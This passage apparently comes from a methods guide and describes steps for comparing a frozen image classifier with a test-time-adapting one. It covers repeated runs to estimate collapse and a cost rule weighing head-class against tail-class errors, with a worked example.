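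5. **Run the frozen model through every test.** It sees the same streams, held-out pictures and returning classes. Where possible, the group also tests a frozen model with corrected outputs. It repeats the runs of the adapting model often enough to estimate how frequently it collapses or does worse than the frozen one.

6. **Apply the costs.** The group puts the measured accuracies into the cost rule, first with the expected share and cost of each rare class and then with the highest plausible ones.

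In the example with 1,000 classes, the adapted model makes 750 fewer errors than the frozen one on the 5,000 head pictures and about 428 more on the 950 tail pictures. Adaptation is worthwhile there only if a tail error is less than about 1.75 times as harmful as a head error.
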